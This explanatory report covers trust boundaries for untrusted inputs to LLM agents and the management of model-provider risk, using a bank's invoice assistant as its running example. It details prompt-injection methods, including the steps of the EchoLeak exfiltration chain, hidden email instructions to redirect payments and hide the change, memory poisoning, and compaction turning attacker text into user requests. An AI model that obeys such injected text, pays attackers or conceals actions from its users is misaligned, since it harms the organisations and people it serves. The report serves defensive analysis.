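# Trust boundaries for untrusted inputs to AI systems and third-party risk management for model providers

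## What does it mean to trust an input, and what does it mean to trust a model provider?

Many organisations now build software on large language models that they did not train and do not run. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model provider is the company that trains or hosts the model and supplies it to others. The deployer is the organisation that builds a system on the model and is responsible for what the system does. With a hosted model, the deployer never holds a copy of the model. Its software sends text to the provider's computers and receives text in return.

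A deployer has to make two decisions about trust. The first is which of the texts that reach the model may direct what the system does, since strangers wrote many of them. The second is how far to rely on a model provider that can change the model after the deployer has tested and approved it.

A bank might set up an assistant on a hosted model to handle bills from its suppliers. The assistant reads the suppliers' emails, looks up the matching invoices in the bank's records and can start payments, the last two through tool calls. A tool call is a request from the model for ordinary software to carry out an action. Engineers call a system in which a model chooses and makes tool calls over several steps an agent.

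### How the assistant's inputs become one text

The bank's developers write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives first, such as to pay only invoices that appear in the ledger and only to the account on file. A clerk then types a request, perhaps to clear the morning's supplier emails. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what follows as a loop. The agent may fetch documents, such as the bank's payment policy, from a store of reference material. It may write out some reasoning about what to do next. The model then produces a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it, and ordinary software runs the call. The result goes into the agent's memory, and the loop starts again at the step where the agent may fetch documents.

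By the time the assistant is ready to start a payment, the model's context contains the developers' rules, the clerk's request, a page of policy, the supplier's email and a row from the invoice ledger. The context is the single sequence of text that a model reads at once. Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation* uses a small customer-service exchange to show how software joins all the messages into one string and passes it to the model, with short markers showing where the system's text stops and the user's text begins.

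The markers do have some effect. OpenAI assigns each message a role and ranks the roles to resolve conflicting instructions. System text ranks highest, followed by developer text, user text, the model's own earlier output, and tool results. But the model itself applies this ranking as it reads, and it may make mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that the model processes the whole context as one sequence despite the separators, so text from an untrusted source can imitate text from a trusted one.

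The bank also cannot simply tell the model to disregard every instruction outside the system prompt and the clerk's request, because agents often have good reason to follow instructions they find. Wang and colleagues give the example of configuration files. Another example is the bank's own policy page, which consists largely of instructions the bank wants the assistant to follow. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to training, in which models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. It cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models do not usably separate instructions from data, and that neither careful prompting nor further training reliably makes them do so.

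### Authority, boundaries and injection

In security, trusting an input means letting its author direct the system, which is different from believing what the input says. A bank may accept a supplier's claim to be owed £8,000 for office chairs after checking its ledger, but the supplier still has no authority to tell the bank's AI assistant which account to pay. An untrusted input is any text or data the model reads whose author lacks authority to direct the system, even if the author is honest.

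A trust boundary is the point in a system where software or people must check or restrict data from a less trusted source before it can affect anything important. The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* describe an attack as a pair, with an untrusted source on one side of the boundary and a "dangerous sink" on the other, where an action changes or discloses something. For the invoice assistant, the source is anyone who can email the bank's accounts department, and the obvious sink is the payment tool.

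A trust boundary should protect both the integrity and the confidentiality of what lies behind it. Integrity means that consequential actions happen only as the people with authority intend, so a payment to a fraudster's account violates it. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. The assistant would violate it by telling one supplier what another charges, even if no money moved. According to the UT Austin slides, backups can restore a deleted file but cannot undo a disclosure. Even so, research on attacks has focused mostly on integrity, which was the target in 30 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed. Only four targeted confidentiality.

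Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its author had no authority to give. In a direct injection, the attacker enters the text as a user, for example in a bank's public chat window. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in content that the model reads while working, without using the system themselves. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

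An attacker would do much the same to the invoice assistant. An email about a late bill might contain text that mail programs do not display, telling the assistant that the supplier has changed banks, that it should pay the open balance to a new account, and that it should leave the change out of its summary. This text would reach the model, but the clerk would see only a routine reminder. The UT Austin slides give a very similar example, with file deletion instead of payment. They also describe a real vulnerability, EchoLeak, through which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out files. Wang and colleagues describe another route, which they call supply-chain injection, where the attacker plants the text in the reference store or in the model's training data.

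### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Narisetty and colleagues place prompt injection in a family of vulnerabilities, already familiar to security engineers, that arise when one channel carries both commands and data without structurally separating them.

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | What fixed or contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | An attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program | Bounds checks, and memory whose contents the processor will not execute |
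| SQL injection | A user's text becomes part of a database command | Parameterised queries |
| Cross-site scripting | A user's text becomes part of a web page's code | Encoding of output, and rules on where a page may load code from |
| Prompt injection | Untrusted text shares one sequence with instructions | Nothing so far |

SQL injection is the most closely related attack and has the cleanest fix. SQL is the language programs use to communicate with databases. A careless web shop might build its query by pasting whatever a customer types as a name into a line of SQL. A customer who types a quotation mark and then a command to delete the orders table can end the name early, and the database may run the rest as a command. With a parameterised query, the shop's software first sends the query with an empty slot for the name. The database works out the structure of the command before it puts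 the name in the slot, so it can't treat anything in the name as a command. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that across this whole family of attacks "detection lost and structure won", and in this case the fix did not require anyone to get better at recognising malicious names.

The cure depends on two conditions that the invoice assistant does not meet. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value, and the database only has to store the value or compare it with others, not understand it. The bank chose a language model to read and understand emails, so the model has to read whatever is in the slot, which puts the attacker's words back among the instructions. Honest emails also contain requests. "Please pay invoice 4417 by Friday" is information about what the supplier wants, but it is also an imperative sentence, and no rule of English grammar marks it as information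 to weigh rather than an order to follow.

David C makes the same point by describing how models work. A model does not handle data and instructions separately; there is "only ever 'next token'", the next small unit of text, which the model predicts from everything before it. Defences that label some passages as data, or train the model to give the system prompt priority, try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. Based on how current models work, he concludes that there is a good chance that developers will never mitigate prompt injection as fully as they have SQL injection. Narisetty and colleagues are similarly cautious, claiming only that defences inside the model can give no guarantee, not that they always fail.

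He advises designers to drop the comparison with SQL and think of a confused deputy, a component that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and so tells designers to limit what a confused model can do. He endorses a rule that came out of an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. This would severely restrict the invoice assistant. A supplier cannot start payments from the bank's account, so an assistant that has just read a supplier's email could not start one either, and starting payments was much of the reason for having it. The engineering difficulty is to recover some of that usefulness without giving the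 supplier control of the payment tool.

### What reliance on a provider involves

The bank also has to decide whether to trust the company that provides the model. Third-party risk management is the process by which an organisation selects, contracts with, monitors and leaves its suppliers. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Fed issued with two other US banking agencies in June 2023, divides this process into five stages, which apply to model providers as well as to other suppliers.

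In planning, the bank works out why it wants the service, what could go wrong, and how it would move the work to another supplier or in-house if necessary. Before signing a contract, it does due diligence on the supplier's finances, experience, security, resilience and dependence on subcontractors. If the supplier declines to share information the bank asks for, the agencies advise the bank to record the gap, understand the risk it creates and consider extra controls or a different supplier. The bank also negotiates performance measures, audit rights, notice of significant changes and exit terms. The agencies say a bank with little bargaining power should work out what risk the contract leaves it with and whether it can accept that risk.

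Monitoring then continues for as long as the relationship lasts. The bank reads the supplier's reports, meets its representatives and tests the bank's own controls. It may also test the supplier's controls directly if the risk justifies it. Termination, or exit, covers the transfer of the work and the return or destruction of the bank's data. A sound exit plan for the invoice assistant would have to include a second model that the assistant had already run on, because a system prompt that works with one model may work less well with another.

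The agencies state that a bank using a supplier remains responsible for meeting the same legal and safety requirements as if it did the work itself. Their guidance lacks the force of law. The National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* explains that a September 2026 proposal would replace the five stages with four components built around risk assessment, but that the 2023 text stays in effect until the agencies adopt a final version. The agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Any customer of a model provider still has to do the work described in the five stages at some point, however regulators organize it.

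Banks also practise model risk management, which is easily confused with third-party risk management when the supplier's product is a model. Third-party risk management covers whether the supplier is solvent, secure and bound by a workable contract. Model risk management assesses whether a model's output is fit for the decisions that people base on it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The bank validates such a model, normally before first use, by examining its design and assumptions and comparing its outputs with what later happened. It continues to monitor the model afterwards. A credit-scoring model from an outside vendor needs both kinds of risk management. The bank vets the vendor, and it also checks whether the borrowers the model scored as safe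 repaid their loans, even if the vendor doesn't share its code and data.

The invoice assistant fits this scheme poorly. It produces text and actions, whereas a credit-scoring model produces estimates, and the agencies explicitly excluded generative AI (models that produce text or other content) and agentic AI from the 2026 guidance. They plan to ask the industry how banks use such systems, according to the OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). Extending the guidance to cover these systems would still leave another mismatch. Comparing outputs with outcomes works for credit scores because most borrowers do not try to defeat the model, but a bank can learn little from a clean record over a hundred thousand honest invoices about how the assistant will handle the first email written to deceive it.

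### Where the two decisions meet

The bank could treat injection and supplier risk as separate matters if its own software checked every payment and the model had no part in the defence. In practice, deployers rely on the model to some degree, and providers train their models to resist injected instructions. This training makes injections less likely to succeed but does not stop them all. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, from tests where attackers adapted their injections to the model while it worked on coding tasks. The attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The rates for a payment assistant that reads invoices could be higher or lower, but a fraudster who can email the bank can also make repeated attempts.

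Suppose the bank tests its assistant against a few hundred forged emails in March and judges the remaining risk acceptable. In June the provider puts a newer model behind the same name. The system prompt, tools and ledger are unchanged, but the share of forged emails that lead to a payment may have risen or fallen, and nobody at the bank has measured it. How much this matters depends on what the bank relies on to stop fraudulent payments. If its payment software refuses any account not already on file for that supplier, the new model cannot send money to the fraudster's account, even if every forged email fools it. If the bank relied on the model to detect forgeries, the provider's update has changed the bank's main defence.

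## Which inputs should count as untrusted?

Trust in an input depends on its author's authority, so classifying an input means finding out who can write to it. This is obvious for a supplier's email, but less so for a model's summary of that email or for a row in the bank's own records that includes a note typed by a stranger. Software can attach a provenance label to each piece of data, which records where the data came from and how far the system should trust it. The table gives a suitable label for each kind of input the invoice assistant might read.

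| Input | Who can write to it | Suitable label | What a too generous label allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The bank's developers | Trusted | Outside text copied into the prompt becomes a standing rule |
| User's message | The clerk | Trusted within the bank's rules | A clerk can lift a limit that the bank set |
| Text the user pastes | Whoever wrote the original | Untrusted | A supplier's words carry the clerk's authority |
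| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or comment there | Untrusted | A stranger directs the assistant |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Untrusted | A stranger directs the assistant, at a time of their choosing |
| Files | Everyone who can edit or supply the file | That of the least trusted editor | An attacker's edit passes for company policy |
| Tool results | The tool's owner, and anyone whose text the tool returns | Set separately for each field | A stranger's note passes for bank data |
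| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | Trusted only after review | The assistant picks a hostile tool, or misuses a good one |
| Stored memory | The assistant, drawing on anything it has read | That of the original source | One email influences every later session |
| Summaries of earlier context | A model, drawing on the whole context | That of the least trusted source | An attacker's text passes for the clerk's request |
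| Messages from other agents | Another model, drawing on whatever it read | That of the least trusted source | An injection spreads from one agent to the next |

### Who writes what the assistant reads

The system prompt should count as trusted only while the developers' software adds nothing to the developers' own instructions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, copies its stored memories into the system prompt at the start of each session. A sentence from an email that HERMES saved to memory can therefore appear among its standing instructions in later sessions.

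Researchers disagree about whether to trust the user's message. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trust only the organisation's policies, the definition of the agent's role and the developers' configuration, in that order of priority. A lower source can fill in what a higher one leaves open, but it cannot permit what the higher one forbids. They don't trust the user's request because the user may be mistaken or malicious. *APEX* (2026), from Tsinghua University and eight other institutions, describes a defence that instead assumes the user's task can be trusted and uses it to determine what the agent may do.

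Both positions make sense for the threats they address. Copty and colleagues worry about users who turn a company's agent to other purposes, and the APEX researchers worry about strangers who hijack an honest user's task. The bank faces both problems. Its clerk, unlike a supplier, may ask the assistant to pay a particular invoice, but she may not send money to an account that is not on file, so her message should count as trusted only within the bank's rules.

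Pasted text arrives inside the user's message, where software can't easily distinguish it from what the user typed. The security analysis in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) explicitly counts it as the user's own words. If the clerk pastes in a supplier's email and asks the assistant to deal with it, the supplier's words gain the clerk's authority. A separate box for pasted documents would let the software keep them apart from what the user typed.

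Web pages and emails are simpler to classify as untrusted, since almost anyone can write them. Checking the sender helps only a little, because a fraudster who breaks into a supplier's mailbox can write from the correct address. Files vary more. A policy document that only the compliance team can edit may be safe to follow, while a PDF attached to an email is as untrusted as the email. Fei and colleagues point out that some coding agents can themselves edit a project's instruction file, which the software loads as a user message in the next session. An attacker who controls the agent once can use that file to give it later instructions that appear to come from the user.

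Tool results often combine text from several authors. When a customer asks a banking assistant how much she spent in March, the list of transactions comes from the bank's own system, but whoever sent or requested each payment may have written its reference. Fei and colleagues use a similar case, in which a transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. They conclude that software should assign trust to each field separately, so that it can trust an amount recorded by the bank without trusting the reference beside it.

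Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because the model reads them before any work begins. A supplier describes what its tool does, and the model relies on that description to decide which tool to call. Many agents now connect to tools on outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. *APEX* reports a 36.2% attack success rate against an agent with no added defence on MCPTox, a set of tests that plants attacks in such tools and their descriptions. The bank can review a description before it connects a tool, but the review is worth little if the supplier can change the text afterwards.

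### EchoLeak, from email to leak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and puts what it finds into the model's context. Anyone could email an employee, even though only employees could use Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the fullest account of the attack, from the people who found it.

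The researchers first had to get their email past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions. They phrased the instructions as a request to the human recipient, without mentioning an AI, and the classifier let the email through. Copilot then had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. Search systems of this kind often compare the meaning of a question with the meaning of stored passages, so an email on a single topic would rarely come up. The researchers therefore wrote a very long email with sections presented as guides to office matters, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each one.

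When the employee asked about one of these matters, Copilot put the email into the context next to the company's own data. The instructions directed the model to put the most sensitive information from the context into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot's software normally removed outside links from answers, but it missed links written in a less common notation. The researchers used this notation for an image because browsers load images without a click.

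Another control limited the browser to loading images from an approved list of sites, but that list included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch other web addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server, with the stolen information in the address. The email also contained an instruction to leave the email out of the answer. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

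The attack got past the classifier, the link filter and the list of approved sites, each of which Microsoft could repair separately. But the design had no boundary between outside email and internal data inside the model's context. Copilot needed to read both, and nothing stopped the email's sender from deciding what happened to the company's data. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation", in which Copilot acts as a confused deputy for the sender.

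Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text with tags and instructing the model to give that text no authority. Tags would preserve the label, but the model could still follow instructions inside them. They also mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Excluding those messages would restore the boundary more reliably, but Copilot couldn't answer some questions about them.

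Aim Labs, Ravia's group, reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such an attack could work against a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often criminals try it. Ravia believes that no setting available to customers would have prevented it, so they depended on Microsoft both to prevent it and to fix it.

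A related flaw, ShadowLeak, would have been even harder for a customer to notice. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that can read a connected Gmail account and browse the web. Hidden instructions in an email could make it search the inbox, then visit an attacker's web address with the results attached. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the visit came from the provider's servers, so the customer's browser and security logs might show no trace of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in August.

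### Judging by source, by content or by task

A genuine invoice with a false account number is a useful test of how to label inputs. Suppose a supplier has delivered £8,000 worth of office chairs to a bank, and the bank owes the money. A fraudster with access to the supplier's mailbox has changed only the account number on the invoice.

If the bank labels inputs by source, it correctly marks the whole invoice as untrusted because it came from outside. But that label doesn't settle what the assistant may do with the invoice. If the assistant must ignore everything untrusted, it can't learn which invoice to pay. If the bank instead treats email from known suppliers as trusted, the assistant pays the fraudster. *APEX* makes the more general point that a defence can't reject information merely because it is untrusted, since a summary of a web page, for example, has to depend on that page.

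Labelling by content means looking for signs of an attack in the text itself, which can work against crude injections. Dash and colleagues tested four injection detectors on text designed to plant false memories in an agent. The best caught 84% of the attacks that contained explicit commands or similar signs, but only 42.5% of those written as ordinary facts or records. Retraining or adapting three of the detectors for this kind of attack made little difference overall. How an agent should treat content can also depend on the agent's job. Copty and colleagues note that a security agent may have good reason to analyse a sample attack that a travel-planning agent should never follow.

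The false account number contains no command at all. It is a string of digits in the place where an invoice normally has one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on what any check can do in this situation if it sees only the text and not who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that the check allows a payment when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A the probability that it does so when an attacker wrote it. Then

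p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the texts the check would receive in the two cases. It is 0 if legitimate and forged records have the same distribution, and 1 if they never overlap. Because the check's decision depends only on the text, its average decision can't differ between the two cases by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.1, a check that allows 95% of payments on genuine invoices must also allow at least 85% of payments on forged ones. A better model may get closer to this limit, but it can't exceed it without information about the author.

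*APEX* instead tests whether the user's task permits this use of the data. It draws on endorsement in computer security, which means deliberately raising the trust given to a piece of data, for example by checking an account number against a verified register. Here, the user's request endorses data for particular purposes. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the defence turns the request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each value in them may come from.

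For the invoice assistant, the contract might permit one payment per approved invoice. The amount could come from the invoice if it matches the ledger. The account would have to come from the bank's file on the supplier. The assistant could use the email to find the right invoice, but software would refuse a payment to the account number printed on the invoice. This is the best of the three answers because it lets a document influence one part of the payment but not another.

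The approach still misses some harmful actions. *APEX* divides harmful actions into three groups: actions the task never authorised, authorised actions that use data in a way the task did not endorse, and actions that are harmful even though the task endorsed both the action and the data. A payment to someone the bank owes nothing belongs to the first group. A payment to the account on the altered invoice belongs to the second if the contract requires the account on file. If the clerk had asked the assistant to pay the invoice using the details on it, the same payment would belong to the third group, because the assistant would have done exactly what she asked. *APEX* acknowledges that its defence does not cover this case, which needs a separate safety rule for the task.

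Fei and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. When a user relies on a document to supply a value, a check can favour genuine documents beyond the limit above only by authenticating the document's source. The bank could require a supplier to confirm a new account through a previously used channel, such as a phone number on file, because another email from the same mailbox would not prove where the document came from.

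The APEX results are encouraging, though they are the developers' own. The attack success rate was zero on five of six benchmarks and 0.56% on the sixth. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, the agent completed 86.6% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 88.7% without it. These results depend on a contract that matches what the user meant. An ambiguous request may produce a contract that blocks legitimate work. If the user asks the agent to carry out all the tasks listed in an email, no contract can be written in advance, because the user has left the decisions to the email's author.

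### How a summary can turn an attacker's text into a request

A correct label helps only if the system keeps it until the assistant acts. Models constantly rewrite what they read, and the new text does not automatically get the original's label.

In long sessions, compaction can obscure which text came from the user. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation nears the limit, the software asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Fei and colleagues examined compaction in Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded, the software inserted the summary as a user message, so a summary of emails, tool results and the user's requests appeared to be something the user had said.

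The mistake matters most when another program relies on user messages to decide what the agent may do. One such program, Progent, reads the user's request, writes a list of permitted tool calls and blocks the rest. In one of the researchers' examples, the customer asking about her March spending had a transaction on her account that contained an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocked the payment. The session then reached its limit, and the summary described the blocked payment as unfinished work. When the customer next asked the agent to carry on, Progent treated the summary as her request and permitted one payment to the attacker.

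The researchers confirmed that the label was the cause by changing where the summary appeared. When it appeared as a user message, the new list of permissions named the attacker in 16 of 30 trials. When it appeared as a tool result, none of the 28 lists named the attacker, although the wording was the same and every summary still contained the attacker's details.

Newer models were better at recognising injected instructions, flagging them as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that retained the attacker's details. They did much worse with false data. In another test, a user gave the agent her landlord's account number and asked about a notice, which listed a different account but contained no instruction to use it. After compaction, she asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed a payment to the account in the notice in 290 of 320 cases (91%), while permissions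 based on her own words never did. The rate fell to 59% when a stronger model wrote the permissions. An agent running under the summary-based permissions completed the false payment in 33 of 80 trials.

These experiments used a modified Progent. The standard version writes its permissions once per session, so a later summary can't change them. Fei and colleagues had it write new permissions for every request because the fixed ones blocked most later tasks. The agent completed 7 of 60 second tasks with fixed permissions and 41 of 60 with new ones. A deployer that wants an assistant for long and varied sessions is likely to face the same choice. The researchers propose saving the user's own messages word for word, with a cryptographic mark that shows where they came from, and basing permissions only on those messages, while still letting the agent read the summary.

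### How memory makes a single injection last

Stored memory has the same problem over a longer period, because an agent with memory saves facts, preferences and past experience for use in later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example very close to the invoice assistant, in which an email falsely describes a user's preference for forwarding outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent that stores this preference might leak every later invoice, even long after the email has left its context, whereas an agent without memory might leak one.

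Dash and colleagues identify four ways in which outside text can enter memory:

- The text contains an explicit instruction to remember something.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the model decides that the text qualifies.
- The software saves a summary when the context fills up or the session ends.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, including any step that an attacker added.

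The agent usually stores the new entry without any check, and current systems have no robust way to track where the entry came from. In a later session, the agent treats the entry as existing knowledge.

The researchers tested these routes on HERMES and on OpenClaw, another popular agent, using the same model for both. The attacker's content entered memory in 67% of cases on HERMES and 34% on OpenClaw. Once there, it affected a later session in 65% of cases on HERMES and 17% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results suggests that the full attack succeeded about 43% of the time on HERMES and 5% on OpenClaw. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memories into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. The figures may not hold for other models, and many of the tests gave the agent the hostile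 text directly in a labelled block, without a tool call. Still, the large difference between two agents running the same model shows how much the risk depends on the software around the model.

Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems by adding hostile text to one tool result and then giving the agent a series of ordinary tasks. Four of the systems stored some form of the text in at least 97% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%, perhaps because it extracts individual facts from a session and discards much of the rest. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the system. When the researchers used another model to tailor the text to each memory system, the range rose to between 9% and 46%.

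The hostile text also spread, because an agent that acted on it sometimes saved a record of what it had done, and that record had the same effect. The new entry looked like the agent's own experience, and deleting the original would not have removed it. A long history of harmless conversations made the attacks less effective because the hostile entry had to compete with more memories. With that history, the attacks stopped working altogether in one system, Letta, but in another, Memora, they still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

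Software must keep the source label with each memory and also use it properly. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system that ranked memories by their relevance to the current question and lowered the scores of those from untrusted sources. The penalty could offset a relevance advantage of at most 0.175, but an attacker gained 0.32 by wording a false memory like the question, so that memory still ranked first. The paper concludes that no penalty of this form would work under the conditions it measured. It proposes, but does not implement, a limit on how many places untrusted memories can take up.

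### What happens when agents pass text to each other

When several agents share a job, each message between them can also lose its label. Fei and colleagues observed that when an agent in Claude Code delegates work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent receives its instructions as a user message even though a model wrote them. They found a more direct version of the problem in smolagents, a library for building agents, which by default presents tool results as user messages and merges neighbouring ones. When they combined smolagents with Progent, all 16 sets of permissions in their banking tests named the attacker, and the agent completed the attacker's action in 11 of the 16.

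*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that false memories pushed their answers towards the attacker's goal in 55% to 67% of cases. Memories that came from other agents or tools did this more often than those that came through the user. A designer who trusts other agents may therefore be weakening checks on one of the most effective routes for attack.

The bank might split its invoice assistant into one agent that reads email and another that makes payments. If the email agent reports that a supplier has changed accounts, that report deserves no more trust than the email it is based on. But applying this rule to the payment agent's whole context would soon become unworkable, because one such report would make everything in it untrusted, including the account details from the bank's own file. The bank can avoid this by labelling each value as trusted or untrusted and having software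 copy the account number directly from the file into the payment, so that no model can change it.

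## Can a model be trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text?

Software can record that an email came from outside the bank, but the record offers no protection if the model treats the email's text like any other text. Several methods are meant to make the model treat outside text differently, either by changing how that text appears in the context or by training the model. Another approach uses a second model to screen inputs before they reach the main one. Nearly all of these methods did very well in their developers' own tests.

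### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models do not usably separate instructions from data, devised a way to measure the separation without any attacker. Each item in their test has a task, a passage of data and a short, harmless instruction unrelated to either, which they call a probe. The task might be to summarise a supplier's email, and the probe might ask for the capital of France. The tester runs the model once with the probe beside the task and once with the probe inside the email, and checks each answer for a telltale word, in this case "Paris". Then

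separation score = (items with the word in the first answer but not the second) ÷ (items with the word in the first answer).

A model scores 1 if it never carries out a probe inside the data that it would carry out as an instruction. The score counts only probes that the model carried out when they were given as instructions, so a model can't score well just by being unable to carry out the probes.

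Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, ran four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the same test set. With no defence, the models carried out the instruction inside the data in 74% to 87% of cases, even though nobody had tried to make it persuasive. These models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so a large hosted model may do better.

### Marking outside text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024, requires no training. The bank's software alters the supplier's email before it enters the context. It might put markers around the email or insert an unusual character between all the words so that every part is marked. It can also encode the whole email in base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model to treat anything in that form as information and never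 to follow instructions in it. Encoding distinguishes the email most clearly from other text, but the model must then decode it correctly, and weaker models make mistakes.

Prompt sandwiching is simpler still. The software repeats the clerk's request after the email, so that the last instruction in the context is the clerk's.

A bank can use either method with any hosted model, since both change only the text the bank sends. Results against fixed attacks vary widely. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) saw attack success rates as low as 1% with these methods on AgentDojo's standard attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that sandwiching did little for small models on another test. The attack success rate fell from 94% to 86% on one model and rose from 55% to 57% on another.

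This training is difficult partly because the model may not use the marks to identify the source of a text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites research showing that models may infer who is speaking from the form of a text, regardless of its true source.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to fix this in training. Their instruction hierarchy, also from 2024, was an early form of the role ranking that OpenAI's models now use. It had three levels: system messages, user messages and tool results. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts between these three levels, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the idea to five. When instructions conflicted, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

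Models did not reliably follow the ranking. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests on GPT-4o-mini in which existing attacks, not adapted to the defence, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several other evaluations in which proprietary models gave too much weight to lower-ranked requests.

OpenAI has since added a level for developers and built a harder training set. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure that narrows down the acceptable responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from the i-th source, counting from the top. Then

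Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The bank's rules allow the invoice assistant to pay only accounts on file, and the clerk's request narrows this to this morning's invoices. If an email asks for payment to a new account, no allowed response can satisfy it, so the assistant ignores that instruction.

This procedure removes only instructions that conflict with higher-priority ones. Suppose an email asks the assistant to send a copy of its summary to an outside address, and neither the bank's rules nor the clerk's request forbids it. If the assistant followed the procedure literally, it would comply. OpenAI's training goes further and also teaches the model to ignore injected instructions in tool results. A deployer would still be wise to write its prohibitions into the system prompt.

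The training itself works as follows:

1. A language model writes a high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a short program that checks whether an answer obeys it. The researchers filter and review these tasks, each of which has an empty slot for a lower-priority message.
2. A second model, with no safety restrictions, writes a message for the slot that tries to make the first model disobey. It tests the message on the current version of that model, sees the result and revises the message within a fixed budget.
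3. The model in training answers the finished prompt several times. The program scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the obedient ones more likely.

Because the second model always attacks the current version, the attacks get harder as the defence improves. Some of the tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses them. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests was 61% rather than 77%.

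Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. Its average score for respecting the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, its score rose from 44% to 100%, but on CyberSecEval 2, a public test, it rose only from 88% to 91%. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, winning 66% of comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, down from 71% before training.

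### Separate channels and learned delimiters

StruQ (Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the fix for SQL injection. Software separates the instruction from the data with reserved separators and deletes any copy of a separator from the data. The separators mean nothing to an ordinary model, so the researchers also train the model to follow them. They take a set of ordinary tasks, add stray instructions to the data in some of them and keep the original answer as the target, so the model learns to carry out only what appears in the instruction part. As *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out, the method depends on the model following the separators, which it has learned to do only from examples.

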